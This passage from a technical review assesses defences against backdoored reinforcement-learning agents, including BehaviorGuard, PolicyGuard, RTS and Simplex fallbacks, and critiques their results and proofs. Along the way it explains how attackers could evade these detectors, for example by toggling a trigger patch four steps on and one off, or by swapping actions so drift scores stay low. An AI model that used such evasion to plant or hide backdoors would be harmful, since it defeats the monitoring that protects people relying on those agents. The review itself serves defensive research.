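| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 1.09 | 15.6 | 0.91 |
| QMIX team | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% | 0.97 | 85.3% | 0.82 |
| COMA team | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 71.3% | 0.60 |
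| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 0.97 | – | – |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 1.21 | – | – |
| Run-to-Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 0.99 | – | – |

With BehaviorGuard, no score or win rate in clean play fell by more than about one percent. STRIP lowered the clean win rate of the QMIX team from 99% to 87% and that of the COMA team from 95% to 79%. STRIP only detects triggers, and the paper doesn't describe what the agent did after an alarm, so these losses may be due as much to the response as to the detector.

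A recovery above 1 is odd, because a defence that only undid the attack would return the agent to its clean score. Yu and colleagues attribute the excess to a regularization effect. In Breakout, the defended agent scored 518 with the trigger and 465 without it, so the attack seems to have improved its play. If the published spreads are standard deviations over 1,000 episodes, each average is accurate to about 4 points, and random variation between games cannot explain the gap. Occasionally replacing an action may stop the ball from repeating a path that hits no tiles, but nobody has checked this.

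Part of the 518 comes from choosing the best percentile. A separate comparison of percentiles gives 517.8 for the 97th and 508.9 for the 95th, which the method is supposed to use. For the other three games, the main results match the 95th percentile, which was also the best or tied for best. A defender without triggered episodes could not choose the best percentile this way, but the effect is small, since 508.9 still gives a recovery of 1.15.

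### Attacks that defeat other defences

Because BehaviorGuard never looks for a trigger, a complicated trigger should be no harder for it than a simple one. Yu and colleagues compared it with SHINE and BIRD, which both reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the agent. These are average recoveries:

| Attack | BehaviorGuard | SHINE | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
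| Bounded changes to rewards | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Patches in four corners, one after another | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| A sequence of actions within a team | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The second row uses the adversarial inception attack, which might not cause a clear jump in a critic's estimates. BehaviorGuard performed equally well against it, which supports monitoring actions instead of rewards.

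Varying the patch size from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 pixels also made little difference in three of the four Atari games. In Space Invaders, the defended score fell from 783 to 652 with the largest patch, a recovery of 0.89. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger patches may cause more corrections.

The results against the untargeted attack are harder to explain. BehaviorGuard raised the Breakout score from 213 to 495 and restored at least the clean score in the other three games. Yet in the three-action example, an agent that gave each action a probability of one third would have a drift score of 1.0, below the clean average of 1.5. If the attack makes the agent's probabilities nearly equal, the drift score should hardly react. The attack may instead make the agent choose confidently but erratically, or the corrections may help for reasons that have little to do with detection. Measuring how often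 the rule fired with and without the trigger would help distinguish between these explanations.

BehaviorGuard is also much faster than projection. Running 1,000 episodes took 16.22 minutes with BehaviorGuard, 18% longer than the 13.75 minutes without it. Calibration beforehand took 18.81 minutes.

### A score that depends only on probabilities

The drift score compares every step with one average over all clean states. When the ball is coming straight down onto the paddle, a healthy Breakout agent should stay where it is. If its action probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the score is 20.25, the same as in the triggered example, because the formula doesn't use the observation. A rare but harmless situation therefore looks like an attack. The five-step rule filters out such situations only if they are brief.

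The opposite error occurs with agents that are nearly always certain. Suppose an agent goes left in 45% of clean steps, right in 45% and stays still in 10%, each time with a probability close to 1. Standing still then scores 5.3, and moving either way scores 1.1. Since 10% of clean steps score 5.3, the 95th percentile is also 5.3. No step can exceed it, so an attacker could freeze this agent for a whole game without setting off any corrections. The verdict on the whole run might still reveal the attack, because the average score would rise from 1.5 to 5.3.

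If the agent stood still in only 3% of clean steps, the threshold would drop to about 1.0 and standing still would score 17. The rule would then detect this attack, but it would also flag every clean step in which the agent stood still. For an agent this decisive, the threshold does little more than separate actions that make up less than 5% of clean play from more common ones. How well the rule works depends on which action the attacker wants the agent to take, and the attacker can find out in advance which actions are common.

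### Reference actions chosen by the clock

The reference action has a similar weakness, because BehaviorGuard looks it up by time step. At step 300 of the clean recordings, the agent may usually have moved left because the ball was on the left. In the current game, the ball may be somewhere else, especially after several malicious actions. Yu and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the method lightweight, and assume the reference stays useful when the environment is similar.

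That assumption is unsafe because clean games do not all follow the same course. Breakout scores varied between clean episodes with a standard deviation of about 125 points. A reference action is therefore only loosely related to the position of the ball, so it is surprising that such corrections would restore full performance.

One explanation is that interrupting a long run of harmful actions is enough, almost regardless of what replaces them. Yu and colleagues found that a replacement probability between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly improved results and higher values added little, which fits this explanation. They don't report the obvious test, which is to substitute random actions for the reference actions and compare the scores. If random actions worked equally well, the clean recordings would matter only for detection. In an environment where a single wrong action is dangerous, either kind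 of replacement could do harm.

### Attacks shorter than five steps

The five-step rule lets at least the first four malicious actions through. Kiourti and colleagues needed to keep the trigger on for about 24 steps to make their Breakout agent lose a life. If the trigger stays on for 24 steps and every score exceeds the threshold, the agent will carry out the first four of its chosen actions and, on average, half of the remaining 20, for a total of 14.

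That may be soon enough in some games. Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents typically need at least 7 malicious steps in a row to fail in Atari games, and at least 10 in the simulated contests. If each action from the fifth step onward has a 50% chance of being corrected, the chance that the first seven all go through unchanged is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. For the first ten, it is 1.6%. A longer attack gives the attacker more chances, and these figures assume that the replacement actions are harmless.

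A trigger that changes the agent's behaviour for only one step can never satisfy the rule. In LavaWorld, where the trigger seems to be visible for only about three steps, the agent would be in the lava before BehaviorGuard could respond. The rule depends on how long the abnormal behaviour lasts, which can be longer than the trigger does. In the contests of Wang and colleagues, the victim agents keep the trigger in memory, so a brief signal from an opponent could still produce the five abnormal steps.

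An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by repeatedly showing a patch for four steps and hiding it for one. If the agent's probabilities return to normal whenever the patch is hidden, the scores never exceed the threshold five times in a row, and the attacker controls 80% of the actions without any correction. A shorter window would make this harder, but Yu and colleagues found that short windows caused premature corrections, while long ones delayed the response too much.

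### Which runs count as normal

Yu and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.90 in every Atari game, but they interpret these scores as measuring how well the detector separates clean policies from backdoored ones, not triggered steps from clean steps of the same policy. A detector could separate the policies by recognizing differences in how two separately trained agents behave.

Yu and colleagues report drift even on clean inputs, but a defender who has only the suspect policy must calibrate on that policy's own clean runs. Any permanent bias in its actions then becomes part of the baseline. With or without a backdoor, the average clean score is half the number of actions, and 5% of clean runs exceed the threshold. To detect drift without a trigger, the defender would need a trustworthy agent for comparison. With only the suspect agent, BehaviorGuard can detect changes when the trigger appears,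 but it cannot determine beforehand whether the policy has a backdoor.

A later test on the competitive games is closer to what a defender needs because it compares 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones for each game. It also shows that the single-agent method is too weak for these games. In sumo, a clean policy's scores vary widely because opponents behave differently, while the backdoored policy's scores were more concentrated. A detector that flags unusually high scores may miss that pattern.

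Yu and colleagues therefore added a third term, the average change in the estimated density from one step to the next. This raised the drift-based method's AUROCs from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean cases, the share of triggered cases detected rose from 45–52% to 88–92%. The third term alone had AUROCs of 0.90–0.93, higher than those of the drift-based method without it.

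It is unclear how the drift score works in these contests, because it requires a probability for each of a fixed number of actions, while the wrestlers and runners choose continuous movements. Yu and colleagues describe the contests as a continuous-action setting but list extending their drift constraint to continuous actions as future work. Anyone who wants to use the method on a robot would need to know how they handled this.

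They also acknowledge that the defender may have to recalibrate when conditions change, for example when the agent meets new opponents or is updated. An updated agent might prefer different actions for good reasons, but its supplier could be the attacker, so the defender would again need a baseline from a clean environment.

### Harmful behaviour made of ordinary actions

Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately keep drift low, leaving this for future work. A simple attack of this kind could use a trigger that makes the Breakout agent swap left and right. At a step where the agent would normally choose left with probability 0.50, right with 0.30 and stay with 0.20, it would instead choose left with 0.30, right with 0.50 and stay with 0.20. The paddle would move away from the ball, but the drift score would remain 0.25 because left and right have the same mean and standard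 deviation in clean play. The tail statistic and the density-change term would not detect the attack either, since they are calculated from the same scores.

*TMT* (2026) addresses this problem in much larger models, with a detector for robots that follow written instructions using camera images. In one of its test attacks, the word "carefully" in the instruction and a red dot in the image together make the robot open its gripper. Robots often open their grippers during normal tasks, so the action alone reveals little about whether the backdoor is active. *TMT* also tests STRIP and several other detectors adapted to these robots, including one that uses the entropy of the planned actions. These detectors had difficulty telling triggered runs from clean runs on unfamiliar tasks.

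TMT uses the model's internal representations instead. After training on clean runs of three tasks, it detected all triggered runs on the remaining tasks in one attack, 83% in the second and 74% in the gripper attack. It raised false alarms in at most 8.6% of clean runs.

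## Scoring each step against a model of normal trajectories

Moving right is an ordinary action in Breakout, but it is a mistake when the ball is falling on the left. BehaviorGuard's drift score doesn't distinguish these cases because it isn't based on the observation. PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, ICML 2026) scores each action together with the current observation and the preceding steps. The score is a measure of uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that the defender fits to clean episodes without using the policy's weights, action probabilities or critic.

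### How a Gaussian process measures uncertainty

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. For any new input, it gives a best estimate of the output and a variance, which is small near the examples and large far from them. A function called the kernel determines what counts as near. PolicyGuard uses the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

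where d is the distance between the inputs x and x′, and ℓ is a length scale learned from the data. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Without any examples, the variance is k(x, x) = 1 everywhere. With examples, it becomes the posterior variance:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each example, K is the table of kernel values between each pair of examples, σₙ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The outputs don't appear in the formula, so once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on where the examples lie.

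Suppose there are two clean points, at 0 and 1, with ℓ = 1 and σₙ² = 0.01. One new input lies between them at 0.5, and another lies far away at 3:

| New input | Distances to the clean points | Kernel values | Variance with the nearest point only | Variance with both points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 0.01 and 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The second clean point removes most of the remaining uncertainty at input 0.5 but makes almost no difference at input 3. A detector with an uncertainty threshold of, say, 0.5 would flag only the input at 3.

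A high variance means only that an input is unfamiliar, so a harmless situation that never came up in the clean episodes can score as high as an attack. *TMT* reports this problem for robots, where several anomaly detectors fitted to normal runs had trouble telling a new task from a trigger.

### From whole episodes to a score for one step

Distances between raw screens are a poor measure of how similar two situations are, so PolicyGuard first encodes each step with a neural network. It takes this design from *EDGE*, a 2021 method by Guo, Wu and colleagues for explaining which steps of an episode matter most to its outcome. EDGE fits a Gaussian process to predict the episode's total reward, and PolicyGuard keeps that training goal. The defender therefore needs the rewards from the clean episodes for training, but needs no rewards once the agent is deployed.

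The procedure is:

1. Run the agent for 20,000 clean episodes of at most 200 steps, and record the observations, the actions and the final rewards.
2. Train a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary of them. The summary at step t encodes the current observation and action together with what came before. The summary after the last step, passed through another small network, encodes the whole episode.
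3. Train the Gaussian process together with these networks. Its kernel is a weighted sum of two parts, one comparing encoded steps and the other comparing encoded episodes.
4. At step t of a live episode, complete the unfinished episode by attaching the later steps, t + 1 onwards, of a recorded clean one. Repeat this with many recorded episodes.
5. Compute the posterior variance at step t for each completed episode.
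6. Discard the lowest and highest quarters of these variances and average the rest. This average, the interquartile mean, is the score for step t.

Taking the interquartile mean keeps one badly matched completion from dominating the score. If eight completions gave variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.90, their ordinary mean would be 0.16, but their interquartile mean would be 0.055.

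The completions the defender attaches affect only the part of the kernel that compares whole episodes, because the encoding of step t depends only on steps 1 to t. At step 50, three quarters of the completed episode comes from clean recordings, so an episode with a new trigger may look fairly normal as a whole. In that case, most of the evidence for an early alarm has to come from the encoding of the step itself.

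The recordings contain up to 4 million steps, and an exact Gaussian process would need a table with a row and a column for each step. PolicyGuard instead summarizes the steps with a few hundred inducing points, which are artificial examples whose positions among the encoded steps are set during training. Guo and Huang give the number of inducing points as 600 in one place and as 100 in the settings for Atari games.

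### What the variance bound covers

The first theoretical result behind PolicyGuard comes from Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*. It limits the variance at x according to the number of examples, B, within a distance ρ of it. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1,

σ²(x) ≤ (B(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + σₙ²) / (B(1 + 2Lρ) + σₙ²)

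provided that Lρ is at most 1. L is the kernel's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which it changes with distance, and is about 0.61 for the kernel in the example above.

With 100 clean points within 0.1 of x, the bound is 0.21. Adding more points at that distance barely lowers it, but if the 100 points lie within 0.01 of x, the bound drops to 0.024. It goes to zero only if the defender keeps collecting more points, closer and closer to x. Guo and Huang conclude that enough clean episodes can push the uncertainty of any clean step towards zero.

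This may take an unrealistic amount of data when the encoding has many dimensions. Lederer and colleagues show that the variance keeps falling if the neighbourhood shrinks slightly more slowly than N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. With N = 4 million, N^(−1/d) is 0.00000025 in one dimension but 0.94 in the 256 dimensions of PolicyGuard's step encoding for Atari games. In 256 dimensions, 4 million examples are hardly closer together than a handful of examples would be. Lederer and colleagues point out that the data need to be dense only along some surface containing x. If clean play occupied a five-dimensional surface within the encoding, the figure would be a much more favourable 0.05.

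A second obstacle is that the bound applies to a Gaussian process that uses every example, while PolicyGuard's variance depends on the distances to a fixed number of inducing points. A clean step far from all of these points keeps a high variance no matter how many episodes the defender records. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that triggered steps score high.

### A theorem that assumes the separation

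A second theorem, meant to supply that missing half, states that a triggered step has a higher expected score than a clean one. One of the conditions Guo and Huang list in the appendix is that the encoded triggered step lies farther from its nearest inducing point than the encoded clean step does, by some margin δ. The score essentially measures distance from the inducing points, so the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. It does not establish whether a trigger produces this extra distance.

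The remaining inference, from a larger distance to a larger variance, also has gaps. The condition concerns only the nearest inducing point, but the proof treats the triggered step as farther from all of them, which doesn't follow. For example, if the inducing points are at 0 and 10, a clean step at 1 is 1 away from its nearest point and a triggered step at 7 is 3 away from its own. This meets the condition, but the triggered step is much closer to the point at 10 than the clean step is.

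Even being farther from every inducing point doesn't guarantee a higher variance. For example, with inducing points at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) in a plane, ℓ = 1 and no noise, a clean step at (0, 1) is about 1.0 from each point and has a variance of 0.63. A triggered step at (1.3, 0) is 1.2 and 1.4 away, but its variance is only 0.50. The function's slope along the line through two neighbouring points can be estimated from its values there, so the process can extrapolate better along that line than sideways. The proof also doesn't cover how the uncertainty at the inducing points, which adds to PolicyGuard's score, differs between the two steps.

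The detector can still work despite these gaps, since distant points usually do have higher variances. A bigger concern is that the encoder may not keep triggered steps distant from normal ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can make an encoder map unfamiliar inputs to the same encodings as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. A Gaussian process on top of the encoder then has a low variance for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

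They trained image classifiers of this kind on small photographs of objects and tested whether the uncertainty could distinguish those photographs from ones of house numbers. With an ordinary encoder, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly. With an encoder constrained to approximately preserve distances, its AUROC was 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958 with the same change. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

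PolicyGuard trains its encoder and Gaussian process jointly, using the same general kind of objective, and Guo and Huang describe no such constraint. An encoder learning to predict the score in Breakout gains little from representing the top left corner of the screen, where nothing affects the game. It could therefore discard the grey square, leaving only the agent's odd actions to detect. Guo and Huang show a two-dimensional map in which triggered steps lie apart from clean steps and inducing points, but such maps can distort distances, so the detection results are better evidence. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that their constrained model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier, so testing the constraint in PolicyGuard would take little extra computation.

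### Learned and hard-coded backdoors

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with corner patches and four two-player contests with opponent triggers. They planted each backdoor in two ways, by training it into the policy and by hard-coding it as an if-then rule. These are the average AUROCs for single steps:

| Method | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, learned | Opponent, hard-coded |
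|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse (a black-box variant for hard-coded backdoors) | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |

STRIP is the best method for learned patches. It blends each observation with clean ones and checks whether the agent stays certain, so it needs the action probabilities. SCALE-UP, also from image classification, checks whether predictions stay the same when the input is scaled. Both methods are no better than chance on hard-coded backdoors.

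Guo and Huang say the methods fail because a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the policy's learned parameters. This makes sense for the methods that search for a trigger. A learned backdoor often responds a little to a pattern resembling its trigger, so a search can gradually improve its guess, whereas an exact rule gives no response until the guess is right. STRIP doesn't search for a trigger. It probably fails because blending fades the patch until it no longer matches the rule, so the normal policy acts as it would on a clean screen. If so, STRIP might work against a rule loose enough to match a faded patch.

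PolicyGuard compares the agent's actions with those it took in clean episodes and never queries the agent with altered observations, so it doesn't matter whether the harmful action came from learned weights or a separate program. SHINE also models trajectories and keeps its accuracy, but it has to wait for the episode to end.

PolicyGuard did worse than its average in the race between ant-like bodies, where its AUROC for the learned backdoor was 0.766, lower than SHINE's 0.781. In the other three contests, PolicyGuard's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.90.

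### What the AUROCs compare

Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the trigger appeared, because an alarm is most useful before the agent has failed. This makes the test harder and more realistic than one that includes later steps, when the agent may already be unable to recover.

Other parts of the design make the figures less certain. The clean steps came from benign policies and the triggered ones from backdoored policies, so a detector could gain some accuracy by recognizing that the agent is different, as in BehaviorGuard's Atari tests. The results for hard-coded backdoors ease this concern, because those agents play exactly like the normal policy until the rule fires, and PolicyGuard did slightly better on them. Guo and Huang also say they fitted the Gaussian process to policies other than the ones they evaluated, whereas a defender would fit it to the suspect agent itself.

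The timing of the triggers could matter too. At each step, the trigger had a 20% chance of starting, and it then stayed on until the end of the game. It therefore started at the fifth step on average, and within the first 20 steps in about 99% of episodes. If the clean steps came from whole episodes, the test partly compared early steps with later ones. This could have raised or lowered the AUROC, depending on how the variance normally changes during an episode.

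The results also don't separate the trigger's effect on the score from that of the agent's behaviour. A patch of random pixels is an unfamiliar input even if the agent ignores it. Showing the same patch to a normal agent would separate the two effects. If the score rose just as much, PolicyGuard would mainly be detecting unfamiliar screens, and would do worse on a trigger like the missing tile, which Guo and Huang didn't test.

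### A newer attack and the alarms it raises

Guo and Huang ran a further test against the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps its false rewards within the range of normal ones. PolicyGuard doesn't look at rewards during deployment, so this restraint shouldn't help the attacker evade it:

| Game | AUROC | Triggered steps detected | Clean steps flagged |
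|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

The AUROCs are close to those for the older patch attack. The defender has several chances to detect each attack, so the share of attacks detected can be higher than the 75% of steps detected. In Pong, the first four triggered steps would all go undetected in 0.4% of attacks if misses were independent, and in 25% if they always came together. Independence is unlikely because consecutive steps share nearly all their history.

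False alarms are a more serious problem. PolicyGuard's false-positive rate of about 10% per clean step means about 20 flagged steps in a clean episode of 200, although Guo and Huang describe it as "rarely raising false alarms" in a summary for general readers.

### Data, computing time and noise

PolicyGuard requires 4 million steps of clean data, about 60 times the 65,000 continuous observations that would probably have been enough for projection in Breakout. Guo and Huang chose 20,000 episodes to balance accuracy against the resources needed for training. Because episodes are limited to 200 steps, the defender would need some rule for splitting longer games into shorter episodes.

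PolicyGuard needed about 64 completions per step for its best accuracy, and accuracy dropped noticeably with fewer. The defender must run each completion through the recurrent network to its end before comparing whole episodes. At step 50 of 200, 64 completions add 9,600 recorded steps to the one new step, so scoring takes the most computation early in the episode, when a quick alarm is most valuable. Even so, Guo and Huang measured latency only slightly higher than STRIP's and SCALE-UP's, and about 9% lower than SHINE's.

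Detection remained accurate for patches from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and for opponent triggers lasting 5 to 20 steps. For the ant race, however, Guo and Huang report AUROCs above 0.85 at every trigger length they tested, but 0.766 for the learned backdoor and 0.827 for the hard-coded one in their main results. They don't explain the difference, so the tests of individual settings are better evidence of trends than of absolute accuracy.

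Random noise in the observations had little effect on accuracy up to a magnitude of 0.2, but accuracy fell significantly beyond that. It was more stable in Pong and Breakout than in the contests. Guo and Huang suspect that the image encoders used for Atari games tolerate noise better than the simpler encoders used for body positions and speeds. This would be a disadvantage for robots, whose sensors often measure positions and speeds. Guo and Huang ran all the tests in simulation, and the conditions they have not validated include noisy sensors and changing environments.

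### An attacker who knows the detector

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows how PolicyGuard works and tries to keep the harmful actions' uncertainty at the clean level. In You-Shall-Not-Pass and the race between humanoid bodies, the backdoor did not work when the attacker poisoned up to 40% of the training data. Above 40% it began to work, but the agent's win rate without the trigger fell significantly and the uncertainty under the trigger rose well above the clean level. In a separate Breakout test with an adapted patch, PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch.

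They conclude that attackers cannot combine an effective backdoor, good clean performance and low uncertainty. Two contests are too few to support this general claim, especially as both used the same attack strategy. Up to 40%, the agent was protected because the attacker failed to train the backdoor, and a better training method might succeed. The test also left out hard-coded backdoors, which need no training and so wouldn't face the same trade-off with clean performance. An attacker limited to actions that look normal in context may still be unable to do much damage, but measuring that would require a test in which the backdoor works and the detector misses it.

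## What to do when an alarm is raised

Guo and Huang argue that scoring each step as it happens allows early intervention, but their experiments measure only detection. After an alarm, the defender can take control away from the agent by stopping the system, handing it to a person or switching to a simpler controller. The defender can also leave the agent in control but replace its observations or actions. These responses need preparation before deployment, and they help only if they take effect before the damage becomes irreversible.

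### Stopping and handing over

Stopping the agent when an alarm is raised is harmless in a game of Breakout, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause the accident the alarm was meant to prevent. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose camera system becomes unreliable over a city. If the drone simply lands, it may come down in trees or on a road.

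One solution is to ensure, before any alarm, that the system can always reach a safe state. The designer first defines a recovery set of states in which the system can remain safe using only the sensors that still work. For a drone, one such state could be standing still on the ground in a field. At every step, the controller plans one course for the task and another that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It adjusts the first course if necessary so that the second always exists. The drone may therefore have to take a longer route that passes suitable landing places.

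The emergency course doesn't use the camera system. A defence against backdoors similarly needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the suspect inputs, because a trigger that falsifies a radio network's telemetry could also mislead a controller without a backdoor that uses the same data.

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft and simulated drones, with failures caused by unfamiliar conditions such as rain. Their safety guarantee requires calibrating the alarm on examples of failures, which a defender cannot collect without knowing the trigger. The emergency course itself doesn't need these examples.

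Earlier work has also been criticized for assuming that handing over to a person is always safe. The backdoored Breakout agent failed after an average of 24 harmful decisions. At 15 decisions per second, a person would have 1.6 seconds to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act, which is probably too little for someone who wasn't already watching.

Human attention is also limited. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies how an agent can learn when to yield control to a human or AI expert if each request carries a penalty. With an untrusted agent, a separate monitor should make that decision, because an attacker could train the agent never to ask for help.

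*EqC* (2026), a paper on robot learning, demonstrates handing control to an AI expert. When a monitor raised an alarm during garment folding, an agent powered by GPT-6 Astra took over from the half-folded state. The agent had needed two stages of preparation for the task, and the demonstration was only a proof of concept.

### Keeping a simpler controller in reserve

Simplex is a standard design for switching controllers. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a baseline controller when safety is at risk. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the baseline controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one can, but it must be simple, and engineers must have verified that it can maintain or restore safety.

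In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in charge after a switch, so a single false alarm permanently deprives the user of the better-performing advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to the advanced controller, which makes false alarms much less harmful. With a backdoored agent, however, returning control too early gives the attacker another chance.

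*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the baseline controller with checks at run time, so even a neural network can serve as the baseline. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. A defender who uses a neural network this way should get it from a different supplier than the agent's, since one from the same supplier might carry the same backdoor.

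A backup controller can recover only from certain states, so the system must switch to it while still in one of them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) predicts a critical angle one step ahead and overrides the learned controller if the predicted angle exceeds a limit. The limit is below the angle at which the backup would need more force than it can apply. For example, if the backup applies 50 units of force per radian and the maximum is 10, it reaches full force at 0.2 radians, so the switch must happen before then.

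The main controller has less freedom when this set of recoverable states is smaller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) enlarges the set by choosing among several backup controllers as conditions change. In tests that included a physical robot, the system stayed safe when experimenters injected faults.

A Simplex decision module usually monitors the physical state, so it can stop a backdoored robot from hitting a wall even if every trigger detector has failed. It would not react to a backdoor that breaks no safety limit, such as one that makes a robot lose a race or a radio controller waste capacity. A defender can switch to the backup controller when either the decision module or a trigger detector raises an alarm.

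### Acting on a predicted observation

Projection alters every observation, but a defender can instead replace only the suspicious ones. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, do this with a learned model of how the environment changes. A patch or a false sensor reading doesn't change the true state, so the previous state and action still allow a prediction of what the agent should be seeing. Their method, RTS, works as follows:

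1. Run the backdoored agent in a clean environment and record 50,000 steps. Add random noise to about 1% of its actions so that the recordings cover more situations.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. During deployment, measure the distance between each new observation and the network's prediction. If it exceeds a threshold, give the agent the prediction instead.
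4. Start the next prediction from whatever the agent received, whether that was a real observation or a predicted one.

A policy can react sharply to small errors, so even an accurate prediction may lead to the wrong action. Chen and colleagues therefore train the network to minimize

‖predicted state − true state‖ + ‖action for predicted state − action for true state‖

Training on the second term usually requires derivatives of the policy, and therefore access to its weights. A defender with only black-box access could still train on the first term.

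Chen and colleagues tested both versions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a backdoored agent at two stages of its training. The trigger appeared for one step or two consecutive steps in every 20. The recoveries below come from the published scores:

| Agent's training steps | Triggered steps in every 20 | Clean score | Attacked score | RTS, state term only | Recovery | RTS, both terms | Recovery |
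|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 | 1,523 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1.01 | 1,516 | 0.97 |
| 800,000 | 1 | 2,994 | 998 | 2,214 | 0.61 | 3,113 | 1.06 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 0.00 | 1,341 | 0.87 |
| 800,000 | 2 | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 0.21 | 3,085 | 1.03 |

The second term made the biggest difference when two consecutive steps contained the trigger, even though it made the predicted states less accurate. For the agent trained for 500,000 steps, the average state error rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the average action error fell from 0.35 to 0.08.

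Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that reward fell by 1.41% under attack. This appears to be the average over all four rows of the table, in which scores above the clean level partly offset a 12% loss in the third row. They don't report how the defended agent performs without an attack, but at least 18 of every 20 steps were clean, so frequent, harmful false alarms would have lowered the scores.

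### How prediction errors grow

If the trigger stays on, RTS has to base each prediction on the previous one. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a given sequence of actions, the error after n predictions is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

where Δ is the largest error in a single prediction. K limits how much one step can magnify the difference between two states when the agent takes the same action in both.

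For example, suppose a robot's lean changes from x to Kx + a when it takes action a, but the model always predicts 0.1 too much. The bound is exact in this case:

| Predictions in a row | Error if K = 0.5 | Error if K = 1 | Error if K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 11.33 |

A robot losing its balance resembles the case in the last column, because a small lean quickly becomes a large one. The agent also chooses its actions based on the predicted lean, so the real robot may fall while the prediction shows it upright.

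These errors can continue after the attack has ended. Suppose K = 1.5, the alarm threshold is 1, and the trigger appears for four steps. On the fifth step the true observation returns, but the prediction is off by 1.32. RTS therefore rejects the true observation and continues from its own prediction, and the error keeps growing. The published algorithm has no rule for ending this loop.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that many methods keep such chains of predictions short for this reason. It also describes training several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. A defender could use RTS for a few steps, then switch to a reserve controller if the alarm continues. Chen and colleagues tested at most two consecutive triggered steps.

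RTS might detect the missing tile in Breakout, because a tile that vanishes when the ball is nowhere near it contradicts the game's dynamics. But one tile changes few pixels, so the distance between the predicted and received images might stay below the threshold. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the actions that the agent would choose in response to each, but they didn't test this.

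The method is less suitable when clean observations contain things the model can't predict. In LavaWorld, the model can't predict what lies outside the agent's view, so a newly visible stretch of lava could raise an alarm. If RTS then replaced the lava with predicted open floor, the agent might walk into real lava.

### Planning the next action again

The defender can leave the observation unchanged and replace the action. BehaviorGuard substitutes reference actions that don't depend on the current state. *Plan2Cleanse* instead uses a simulator to look for a better action from the current state.

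This online planner depends on the results of the search before deployment. In contests between two agents, that search stores the opponent's action sequences that reliably made the agent fail. It treats similar actions as dangerous too, and marks several states on the way to each failure. During deployment, the procedure is:

1. Check whether the opponent's current action falls in a dangerous region. If it doesn't, let the agent act normally.
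2. If it does, copy the current state into the simulator.
3. Simulate the next few steps many times. The first simulation uses the agent's own actions. The others add small random changes to its first few actions and then let it continue unaltered. An assumed policy supplies the opponent's moves.
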